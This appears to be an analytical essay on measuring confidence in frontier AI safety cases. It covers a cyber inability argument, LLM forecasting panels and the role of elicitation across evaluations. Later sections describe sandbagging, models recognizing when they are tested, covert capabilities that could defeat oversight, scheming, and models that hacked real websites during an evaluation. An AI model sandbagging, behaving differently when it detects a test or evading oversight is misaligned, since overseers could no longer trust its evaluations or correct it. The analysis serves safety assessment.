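In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) scored part of an argument that an AI system is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Safety researchers call this kind of argument an inability argument, because its conclusion is that the system could not cause the harm even if somebody tried to use it to do so. In other kinds of safety argument, researchers accept that the system has the ability but argue that its developers can control it or have good reason to trust it.

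The starting point was a template that Goemans and colleagues published in 2024. Its top claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The claim in one branch is that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards. Developers of the strongest models could hardly claim this now. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute switched off the cyber safeguards of three OpenAI models and had them attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Two of the models solved the test, the institute's hardest of this kind to date.

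The other branch deals with novel attacks. Nobody can test in advance for unknown kinds of attack, so the template relies on monitoring after deployment. Barrett and colleagues expanded this branch with hypothetical details and scored one fragment of it. That fragment still applies to today's models because it depends on how fast a company can react, not on how weak its model is.

### Seven days and seven inputs

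The fragment's conclusion is that the company needs at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the AI system offline. Three subclaims support this seven-day claim:

- Incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day.
- The developers revise the safety case within five days of detecting a novel attack.
- They take the system offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

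Each subclaim rests on one item of evidence and one side-claim. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol, and the side-claim is that the test was representative of real conditions. A seventh input, the side-claim for the whole step, is that the three activities follow one another without delay.

The seven days matter because another part of the argument claims that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion in losses in the seven days after its detection. That claim doesn't cover losses before detection, so slow detection would weaken both parts of the argument.

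Barrett and colleagues chose the following confidence values for illustration.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

They gave the side-claim about delays 0.8 and applied the two original rules of Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method. The confidence product gives the seven-day claim a confidence of

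$$0.48 \times 0.81 \times 0.56 \times 0.8 = 0.174$$

Under the sum-of-doubts method, the seven doubts add up to 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5. One minus 1.5 is −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero. The zero is a worst-case minimum, so it doesn't show that the company will miss its deadline.

### Why 95% confidence needs 99.3% in every input

No executive would deploy a system on 17% confidence, so Barrett and colleagues asked how good the inputs would have to be for the seven-day claim to reach 95%. If all seven have the same value $p$, the two rules require

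$$p^7 = 0.95 \ \Rightarrow\ p = 0.9927 \qquad\qquad 1 - 7(1-p) = 0.95 \ \Rightarrow\ p = 0.9929$$

The two results are close because small doubts rarely coincide, so multiplying confidences and adding doubts give nearly the same answer. For the seven-day claim to meet the requirement, the doubts in its seven inputs can total at most about 5 percentage points, or 0.7 points each if split evenly. The doubts in the printed inputs total 150 points, thirty times that limit. An uneven split doesn't help much, since one input at 95% would reach the limit and the other six would have to be certain.

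The seven-day claim is also a small part of a larger case. The published cases that Diemert and Weber counted average 110 items of evidence. If a top claim needed 110 independent inputs, 95% confidence in it would require about 99.95% confidence in each input. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify even 99.3% for a claim about how executives will behave in a future emergency. They add that their result applies to arguments in which every part is necessary, and that several diverse arguments for the same claim might support higher confidence.

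### Which input to repair first

Barrett and colleagues calculated gains for only two defeaters, not all seven inputs. The following ranking is newly calculated from their values by setting each input to 1 in turn and leaving the others unchanged.

| Input | Confidence | Seven-day claim if certain | Gain, product | Gain, sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for detection | 0.6 | 0.290 | 0.116 | 0 |
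| Side-claim that the shutdown test was representative | 0.7 | 0.249 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Side-claim for detection | 0.8 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Evidence for shutdown | 0.8 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Side-claim about delays | 0.8 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Evidence for revision | 0.9 | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Side-claim for revision | 0.9 | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0 |

Under the product, the weakest input always ranks first. The ranking is still informative here because a side-claim comes second. Repeating the company's shutdown test until nobody doubted the result would add only 0.044, while showing that the test resembles a real emergency, with customers complaining and revenue at stake, would add 0.075.

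Under sum of doubts, no single repair raises confidence above zero. Making the detection evidence certain removes 0.4 of the doubt, but 1.1 remains. An analyst who changed one input at a time would find seven gains of zero and might wrongly conclude that nothing was worth repairing. Some pairs of repairs do raise confidence, but only if one of the two makes the detection evidence certain. Confidence rises to 0.2 if the side-claim about the shutdown test also becomes certain, and to 0.1 if any one of the inputs at 0.8 does instead. The analyst could also rank the inputs by leaving confidence at −0.5 rather than rounding it up to zero. Each gain then equals the doubt about that input, and the order is the same as under the product.

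Setting any one input to zero gives zero under either rule, so the loss is the same for every input. Zero is also a harsh way to represent missing evidence. Barrett and colleagues describe a measure of how much an item of evidence contributes, which subtracts confidence in the claim before the evidence from confidence after it. Suppose assessors were 70% confident in a timely shutdown before anyone tested the protocol, and the test raised this to 80%. Without the test, confidence in the seven-day claim would fall from 0.174 to 0.152. If they had started at 20%, it would fall to 0.044. The input is 0.8 in both cases, so the calculation also needs the earlier confidence to show how much depends on the test.

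Extra work would help most on detection, and Barrett and colleagues suggest two sources of evidence for it, automated analysis of dark-web chat groups and threat reports shared between companies' security teams. A second source adds most when its finding would be unlikely given the first source alone but likely if the claim is true. If the 0.6 came from one source and an independent second source also justified 0.6 by itself, together they would justify 0.84, which would raise the seven-day claim from 0.174 to 0.244. If both sources learned of attacks from the same reports, the second would add almost nothing.

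The input with the largest gain is also the hardest to estimate. The argument includes monitoring because nobody can foresee a novel attack, which also makes it hard to be confident that monitoring would detect one. Assurance 2.0 lets a team accept a remaining doubt after assessing its risk, but Barrett and colleagues point out that this assessment would require the same missing knowledge about the attack. They suggest putting more effort into making systems resilient to attacks of any kind.

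### Two defeaters and their priority scores

The fragment has two defeaters. The first is that novel attacks in the past went undetected for many weeks. The second is that people under pressure to keep a system online may not follow the shutdown protocol. Barrett and colleagues propose a method for deciding which to investigate first. A team starts with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then takes those that would force large changes to the system or the argument. It ranks the rest with a score:

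$$\text{priority} = \frac{w_P \times \text{probability} + w_I \times \text{impact}}{w_E \times \text{effort}}$$

Probability is the chance that the defeater is correct. Impact, the sensitivity term, is the rise in top-claim confidence if the team refutes the defeater. Effort is a judgment between 0 and 1 of how much work the investigation needs. Each $w$ is a weight that the team chooses, and the example sets them all to 1. The last row of the table leaves out impact.

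| | Undetected attacks | Ignored shutdown protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Change in evidence if refuted | 0.6 to 0.85 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Priority score | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| Score without impact | 1.25 | 0.81 |

The printed impacts come from subtracting rounded totals; more exact values are 0.073 and 0.022. The difference hardly matters because the sensitivity term has so little influence on the score. Probability accounts for 90% of the numerator for the first defeater and 96% for the second, so removing the impacts leaves their order unchanged. The second defeater would need an impact of about 0.46 to match the first's score. Under the product, complete certainty about the shutdown evidence would give it an impact of only 0.044.

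Barrett and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis to choose the weights, but no positive weights could change this order, because the first defeater is more probable, has the larger impact and takes less effort to investigate. A pair in which the more probable defeater had the smaller impact would have tested the method better.

The weight on effort does not affect any ranking, because it divides every score by the same number. Doubling $w_E$, for example, halves all the scores. The weight therefore can't help a team with few resources take more account of effort, which is one of the reasons Barrett and colleagues give for introducing weights. Raising effort to a power would work, since squaring it penalizes a difficult investigation more heavily than an easy one. The effort estimates do affect the ranking. If the two defeaters' estimates were swapped, the scores would be 1.04 and 1.13,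 and the second defeater would come first.

The score also adds a defeater's probability to its impact, although the two belong to different outcomes. Confidence rises by the impact only if the team refutes the defeater, which becomes less likely as the probability rises. Barrett and colleagues put probable defeaters first so that the team finds a real fault before doing work that the fault would make useless. That aim is sensible, but it differs from raising confidence. A team that wanted the largest expected rise would multiply each impact by the chance of refuting the defeater, which gives 0.25 × 0.073 = 0.018 for the first and 0.35 × 0.022 = 0.008 for the second. Two lists, one for finding faults and one for raising confidence, would be easier to interpret than a combined score.

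It is also unclear what the second defeater attacks. The priority table classifies it as a doubt about a side-claim, which fits its content, since pressure on managers is a reason to think the test was unlike a real emergency. Yet the calculation raises confidence in the evidence instead. Raising confidence in the side-claim by the same 0.1 would have a similar impact, 0.025 rather than 0.022. But full certainty would add 0.075 for the side-claim and 0.044 for the evidence, so the most a team could gain by answering the defeater depends on which of the two it is attached to.

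A larger problem is that the baseline of 0.174 leaves the defeaters out, so refuting one raises confidence above that baseline. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a doubt should add confidence or only restore what the doubt took away. Suppose it only restores the printed value, and that a correct defeater leaves the evidence with no support. With both defeaters unresolved and independent, confidence in the seven-day claim is 0.174 × 0.25 × 0.35, or about 0.015. Refuting the first multiplies this by four, and refuting the second multiplies it by almost three. The order is again the same, but 17% looks far too high for a claim that probably has a fault in its detection evidence. Assurance 2.0 is stricter and treats a claim as unsupported until somebody resolves every defeater against it, so the confidence values in the priority score have no official standing when a team needs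 them.

### Whether the product is exact

Barrett and colleagues thought the product might be misleadingly low because it treats the three subclaims as independent. The same budget and people might support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so the three would tend to succeed or fail together.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the product is exact for this example. The definitions of the later subclaims depend on the earlier ones, because revision starts when somebody detects an attack and shutdown starts when the safety case no longer holds. The value for shutdown is therefore confidence in a timely shutdown given that detection and revision have succeeded. Multiplying such values follows the chain rule for conditional probabilities, which doesn't assume independence. Their result is 21.8% because they leave out the side-claim about delays, and including it brings the figure back to 17.4%.

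The reply is correct if the assessors estimated the values that way. Someone asked "How confident are you that the company would shut the system down within a day?" may think of all possible emergencies, including those in which monitoring has failed and everyone is confused. The right question is how confident they would be if monitoring had caught the attack within a day and the team had revised the safety case on time. If the same well-funded team does all three jobs, the answer to the second question should be higher. Barrett and colleagues made up their values, so nobody can check which question the values correspond to. The evidence and its side-claim need the same treatment within each subclaim.

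Even with the right values, the product gives the probability that the company meets all three deadlines, which is more than the seven-day claim requires. A company that took two days to detect an attack, four to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down would miss the first deadline but still finish in seven days. Barrett and colleagues note that a quick revision would leave more time for the shutdown, but both their calculation and the reply treat every deadline as necessary.

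A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the three delays are independent and exponentially distributed, as waiting times are often modeled, and that each step meets its own deadline with the probability in the first table (0.48, 0.81 and 0.56). The company then meets all three deadlines with probability 0.22, but finishes within seven days with probability 0.71. Improving revision raises the product least, because that step already has the highest confidence, but it helps most in the timing model, because revision is the slowest step. The probability of finishing within seven days would rise to 0.96 if revision took no time, compared with 0.84 for detection and 0.81 for shutdown.

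Modelling the detection delay as exponential may be too optimistic. If monitoring either takes the full day or misses the attack for weeks, as in the first defeater, the company finishes in time with probability 0.37. Improving detection then gives the largest gain again, since catching every attack within a day would raise this probability to 0.78. The choice between speeding up the revision and improving the monitoring therefore depends on how long the late detections take. None of the seven inputs represents this, so varying them one at a time could not show that it matters.

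### A panel of language models

All these calculations need numbers for the leaves. The railway surveys collected these from human experts, but Barrett and colleagues lacked the time and access to do this, so they asked a language model instead. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own.

Their panel was 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to which they assigned 40 roles such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. Each copy read a description of a possible event and estimated its probability. The researchers used a high temperature, which makes a model's answers more varied. The process stopped if the standard deviation of the answers was below 10 percentage points. Otherwise each copy received a summary and answered again, for up to five rounds. The final estimate was a weighted average that gave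 more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds. This gives less weight to a copy that improved its answer after seeing a good argument from another.

Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions appeared after the model's training data ended in October 2023, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. It achieved this despite being at a disadvantage, since some human forecasts were made more than six months after the model's data ended. The panel also tended to disagree more on the questions it got wrong, although the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.053).

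Well-calibrated forecasts do not necessarily rank events by likelihood. If 40% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but does not show which events are more likely. Barrett and colleagues attribute the panel's better calibration score to its probabilities being less extreme than the human ones.

They then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the original template, ten times each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ten runs.

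| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5% |
| Developers have reasons to avoid a shutdown | 67% ± 6% |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4% |
| Developers cannot see how others enhance the model | 62% ± 7% |
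| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% ± 5% |

Seven of the eight estimates lie within 11 points of each other. If the errors are normally distributed, a single run would put even the highest and lowest of those seven in the wrong order about one time in twelve, and would misorder neighboring defeaters almost half the time. Averaging ten runs reduces the random variation, but it cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time. Estimates from fifty copies of one model are more like repeated readings from one instrument than estimates from fifty independent experts. Barrett and colleagues treat the small standard deviations as a sign of reliability, but small deviations show only that the model gives similar estimates each time.

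The defeaters are also vaguely worded. Unlike a Metaculus question, "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has no date or rule for deciding the answer. Some attacks surely do stay undisclosed, so a reader could defend an answer close to 100%. The safety case needs the probability that undisclosed attacks are common or serious enough to undermine a particular claim. Good performance on questions with clear answers is weak evidence of good performance on questions like this one.

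The errors in these estimates happen not to change the order of the priority scores. The defeaters about monitoring and shutdown closely match the two in the fragment, and replacing the invented probabilities with 71% and 67% gives scores of 1.32 and 0.88. Swapping the two estimates gives 1.25 and 0.93.

Calculating absolute confidence is much more demanding. The panel stops when its answers have a standard deviation of less than 10 points, whereas 95% confidence in the seven-day claim allows only 0.7 points of doubt per input. A method that tends toward moderate probabilities will also rarely produce an estimate of 99.3%. If the panel gave 95% for all seven inputs, their product would be only 70%.

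### Evidence from 2026 on models as judges

Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4o-mini, so a panel of newer ones should be better at many kinds of forecasting, though judging safety research may be an exception. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. On the benchmark's 92 pairs, other experienced researchers would score an estimated 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the weakest scored about 41%. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so most of the models showed no clear ability.

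This is indirect evidence about safety cases, because choosing between proposals differs from estimating the probability of a defeater, and the benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. But unlike Metaculus questions, both tasks require judgments about AI safety that no quick test can settle. The results are a reason to validate a panel on safety judgments before using its numbers for leaves such as "the shutdown test was representative". The forecasting results are the better guide for leaves about events that will soon either happen or not.

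Unlike members of a Delphi panel, the models also judged the pairs without exchanging views. Doing so might help, but the results for human researchers are mixed. Baig and colleagues had researchers score proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Across all judgments, agreement with researchers outside the pair was 53% before discussion and 49% after it. Among judgments where the researcher reported strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%. Discussion seems to have helped mainly by showing which judgments deserved trust. In a safety case, that would be a reason to ask assessors how sure they are after each discussion and return to the leaves where they remain unsure. The panel of Barrett and colleagues instead gives most weight to whoever changed their judgments least.

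Baig and colleagues also found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. An analyst who uses models to compare defeaters should therefore ask each question in both orders. If the estimates shift by about 25 points, the analyst should use that range to calculate a swing, because it is far wider than the 4 to 7 points between repeated runs of the panel. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to provide the estimates for now, alone or with help from models.

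## An AI inability argument whose evaluations share one assumption

Barrett and colleagues suggested that several diverse arguments for the same claim might ease the requirement of 99.3% confidence in every input. A developer testing for a dangerous ability can run a benchmark, a trial with human users and a series of attempts by experts. These tests seem diverse, and any of them might reveal the ability, but all of them can miss it for the same reason.

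### Three evaluations and one assumption

Suppose the top claim is that a new model could not significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon. The model scored poorly on a benchmark of laboratory problems. In a trial, amateurs using the model did no better at harmless practice tasks than amateurs using a search engine. In expert red-teaming, biologists spent weeks trying to get useful help from the model and failed.

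These results are weak evidence unless the testers drew out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. Good elicitation depends on the prompts, the tools, how long the model may work and whether it holds back. Suppose that, with good elicitation, the three evaluations justify confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and any one of them would be enough to support the claim. The product of the doubts is then 0.003, which gives a combined confidence of 0.997.

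Now suppose the assessors are 90% confident that elicitation was good, and would have only 30% confidence in the claim if it was not. Confidence in the top claim becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.997 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.927$$

Doubt has risen from 0.3% to 7.3%, and 7 of those 7.3 percentage points come from the possibility of poor elicitation.

| Node | Confidence | Slope | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
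| Elicitation was good | 0.9 | 0.697 | 0.070 | 0.627 |
| Benchmark | 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| Trial with users | 0.85 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Expert red-teaming | 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.011 |

The slope for the assumption is about 26 times that for the benchmark. An analyst who left the assumption out of the tree would rank the benchmark first and might spend the remaining budget on more questions for it. But extra evaluations that rely on the same elicitation could not raise confidence above 0.93, however many were run.

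The 0.3 is also an input, and raising it to 1 would add 0.07, as much as making the assumption certain. To raise it, the developer needs evidence other than test results, such as proof that the training data contained nothing relevant to the ability.

The doubt in the top claim comes mainly from the assumption the evaluations share. If each evaluation had its own independent 10% chance of poor elicitation, that doubt would be about 1.2%. A developer could make the evaluations more independent by giving them to teams that use different prompts and tools, but this would not help if the model recognized all three as tests and deliberately underperformed.

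### Scores that rise with a larger budget

Recent experiments show that a standard test can miss much of what a model can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied how much computing a model could use while answering, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Their main experiment ran six models on five benchmarks, with five attempts at each task under each condition. Models could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and submit revised answers.

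| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
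| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. On 71 hacking challenges from an earlier data set, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so even their scores at that budget are only lower bounds on their ability at those tasks.

The gain from repeated submissions also depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, they doubled the score when the models were told whether each answer was right, but raised it by only 39% when they were not. Someone breaking into a computer gets this feedback automatically, because the attack either works or fails, while someone growing a microbe may wait days for it.

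Confidence in elicitation therefore has to be set separately for each ability. A developer can check part of it by raising the budget until the score stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues warn that such a plateau may reflect the test setup, so better tools could still raise the score. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that on some tasks where models act as agents, the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version.

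McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks. A developer who keeps the same budget may therefore miss more ability with each new model.

### Models that recognize a test

A generous budget does not help if a model deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging. To sandbag only during evaluations, a model must tell them from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can make this distinction. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, then asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

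Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

The mix of transcripts could account for some of this, since 76% of the tests were chats, compared with 56% of the real use. A model that called every chat a test and everything else real use would score about 0.60, so the mix explains only part of the result. Li and colleagues also found two biases in earlier methods. Every model they tested judged transcripts written by one Claude model to look the most like real use, and questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another. They choose questions separately for each model and partly correct for which model wrote the transcripts.

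There is also evidence from inside the models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports training a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. In every model, the classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

None of these results shows that a model has sandbagged. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can recognize a test when asked may never consider the question on its own. They do cite cases of unprompted recognition, such as Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite experiments in which researchers changed safety-relevant behavior by altering activity linked to test awareness.

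The inability argument should have separate nodes for weak elicitation and sandbagging. The evidence for weak elicitation is direct, because a larger budget produced higher scores. The evidence for sandbagging shows that models have the opportunity to sandbag, but assessors must still judge whether a particular model would. Neither body of evidence yields the 90% in the example.

### What Anthropic does in its risk reports

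To address such doubts, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* describes in words how much reassurance each kind of evidence gives. It finds strong reassurance against harm that would require long, reliable work without detection, and less against harm from a single action. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 rates the overall risk as "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic's general Risk Report of February 2026 makes the inability argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the model had already outgrown most of Anthropic's tests for this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its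 tools, and the lowest answer employees could choose was "<50% chance".

Five employees at first gave a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four moved to the lowest option and one never answered the question directly. Even sixteen answers of "<50%" would be compatible with a risk of 49%. The answers also shared a source of bias, because the survey told respondents that Anthropic would use the results to help rule the ability in or out. METR doubted that employees could judge the upper limit of what a model might do with better elicitation, especially if they had not used it much.

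METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It based that agreement on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a risky field of research. Public use is valuable because many people try prompts and tools that the developer's testers did not. In the three-evaluation example, this evidence would raise the 0.3.

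Anthropic's August 2026 report has a more formal structure. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the report divides the risk from misaligned models into several kinds and treats each as a product of three factors: how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm would escape the company's safeguards. Anthropic rates most of these factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat low".

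Many of the ratings rely on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them secretly defeat the company's oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic acknowledges in its report that many other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic has therefore identified an important shared assumption without calculating anything.

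Suppose, for illustration, that strong covert capabilities would make hidden misalignment ten times as likely and let ten times as much of the harm escape the safeguards. The product of these two factors would rise a hundredfold, while changing either one alone would raise it only tenfold.

Mowshowitz also points out that the evidence against covert capabilities comes largely from evaluations, which a model with such capabilities might recognize. Anthropic's ability to notice problems is in doubt too. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic discovered only in a later review.

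Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Mowshowitz finds no strict definition of these terms, so readers cannot tell how large the change was. Neither Mowshowitz nor *making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes numerical confidence in the report's claims or a numerical sensitivity analysis.

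### Bayesian networks for cyber misuse

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an early attempt to quantify the risk of AI misuse, reports eleven experts' estimates of how much a model with a given benchmark score would help someone create and spread malware. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) then built nine Bayesian networks, each for a different kind of cyberattack. Each network calculates expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage from each success.

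They estimated these factors without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with an AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for AI-assisted attacks in one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. To cover more scenarios, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different experts made estimates for all nine scenarios.

To find out which factor AI changes most, Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method for dividing a total among its causes. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its own increase. If every factor rises,

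$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\log m_i}{\log m_1 + \log m_2 + \log m_3 + \log m_4}$$

where $m_i$ is the number by which AI multiplies factor $i$. For example, suppose AI doubled the number of attackers and multiplied attempts by 1.2, the probability of success by 1.5 and damage by 1.1. The number of attackers would then account for half of the increase and the probability of success for 29%.

No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, although attempts per attacker never ranked first. Murray and colleagues also calculated how much the distribution of total risk would change if one factor became known. All four factors again contributed similarly to the uncertainty. A defender can't rely on one general priority and has to look at each scenario.

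Both analyses compare the four factors, but every network also has a benchmark score above them. The score records the hardest task that an AI can complete in a single attempt, and the estimates with AI depend on it. If a single attempt understates the AI's ability, several factors will be too low together. Raising all four by 20% would roughly double the total risk. An analyst could include uncertainty about elicitation by entering a range of scores, but the published comparison of factors does not measure the effect of that uncertainty.

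### A procedure for the analysis

A useful analysis of the three-evaluation argument would take five steps:

1. Add a node for each assumption that several pieces of evidence share, and estimate confidence in the claim if the assumption fails.
2. Give every leaf a range.
3. Try each combination rule that someone could reasonably defend.
4. Report how often each node ranks first across all these variations.
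5. Repeat the analysis when the model, its tools or its safeguards change.

The first step depends on people asking, as with the specification and the oracle, what single mistake would make several evaluations wrong.

In the second step, the ranges may be poor. Murray and colleagues tested whether experts who disagreed with the group also gave wider ranges, as they should if they recognize that they might be wrong. The correlation averaged only 0.38 and ran from 0.08 to 0.8. Their method usefully takes all the values in each run of the calculation from one expert, so a generally optimistic expert stays optimistic throughout the run.

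In the third step, the analyst has to judge how much the three evaluations overlap even when elicitation is good. They might all test the same narrow set of laboratory skills. Their combined confidence is 0.997 if they are independent and 0.9 if they overlap completely. Making the assumption certain would raise confidence in the top claim to this combined value, whereas making any one evaluation certain would raise it to 0.93. Making the assumption certain therefore gives the largest gain only if the combined confidence is above 0.93.

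In the fourth step, confidence in elicitation can range from 70% to 98%, and confidence in the claim after poor elicitation from 10% to 50%. Each evaluation can be up to five points higher or lower than its original value, and the overlap can range from none to complete. If all values in these ranges are equally likely and independent, the assumption has the largest gain in about 80% of cases. In the rest, the three evaluations tie for first place.

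The result is very different if the claim needs all three evaluations, as it might if each covered a different way for the model to help. With the original values, combined confidence is 0.612 and confidence in the top claim is 0.58. Red-teaming has a gain of 0.14, while the assumption has a gain of 0.03. Analysts should report this case separately instead of averaging it with the others, because they can find out whether the claim needs all three evaluations by reading the argument.

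The fifth step matters even when a new model gets the same test results as the old one. If the new model is better at recognizing tests, or benefits more from large budgets, confidence in elicitation might fall from 90% to 80%, which would lower confidence in the top claim from 0.93 to 0.86. New tools can have the same effect by giving users abilities that the original tests did not cover. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) addresses the related problem of updating confidence while a system is in use.

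### Where untested ability appears

The single figure of 0.927 depends partly on the guess of 0.3, which belief functions do not require. Suppose the three evaluations have beliefs of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, with the rest left as uncertainty. If elicitation was poor, the evaluation results neither support the claim nor count against it. The table shows how confidence in the top claim changes with what the developer knows about elicitation.

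| What the developer knows | Belief in elicitation | Top claim: belief | Top claim: disbelief | Top claim: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence that it worked | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Some evidence that it failed | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Some evidence that it failed, and a better test found the ability | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

An ability that has not been properly tested counts as uncertainty, and one that has been found counts as disbelief. In the last row, Dempster's rule combines the better test, which has a disbelief of 0.95, with the earlier evidence, and the conflict between them is 0.28.

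A single figure of 50% for elicitation in the second row would instead have given the top claim 0.65, which looks like moderate support for an argument that nobody has checked.

The ranking stays the same. With good evidence about elicitation, the gain in belief is 0.10 for the assumption and 0.003 for each evaluation. Missing evidence about elicitation calls for a check, while evidence that elicitation failed calls for better tests, but both become uncertainty in the top claim. The analyst therefore also has to report the values for the assumption to show what to do next.

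### Guessed inputs and stable rankings

Nobody has data on how often AI models help amateurs make biological weapons, so a critic can fairly object that the leaf values in such an argument are guesses and that a sensitivity analysis only rearranges them. Murray and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think comparisons within and between their models may still be useful.

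This reply works well for part of the example. As confidence in elicitation rises from 70% to 98%, with the other inputs at their original values, doubt in the top claim falls from 21% to 1.7%. That twelvefold difference is too large for setting a deployment limit. But the assumption ranks first by gain from 70% until confidence in elicitation exceeds 99.6%, so the developer can act on the ranking without knowing the level of doubt.

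The reply fails when two nodes have similar confidence values. Suppose the analyst splits the 90% into 94% confidence that the testers used good methods and 96% confidence that the model did not sandbag, which multiply to about 90%. The methods now rank first for improvement. If each guess could be off by up to four points either way, with every error equally likely, the true order is the reverse about 28% of the time. The order matters because a larger token budget addresses poor methods but does little about sandbagging.

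It can also fail when people misjudge some kinds of input more than others. In the ransomware scenario, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If the experts expected AI to double the number of attackers, an estimate 70% lower would imply a 40% decrease. Replacing the experts with Claude could therefore change which factor ranks first, as well as lower the estimated risk.

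A stable ranking can be misleading. Suppose the analyst leaves out the elicitation assumption, treats the evaluations as independent and varies each by five points as before. The benchmark then has the highest slope in 88% of cases, compared with 80% for the assumption in the fuller analysis. The ranking is more stable, but the model omits the source of nearly all the doubt.

Finally, some decisions depend on the level of confidence. A developer can use a ranking to decide to work on elicitation next, but not to decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

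### A trial with planted defects

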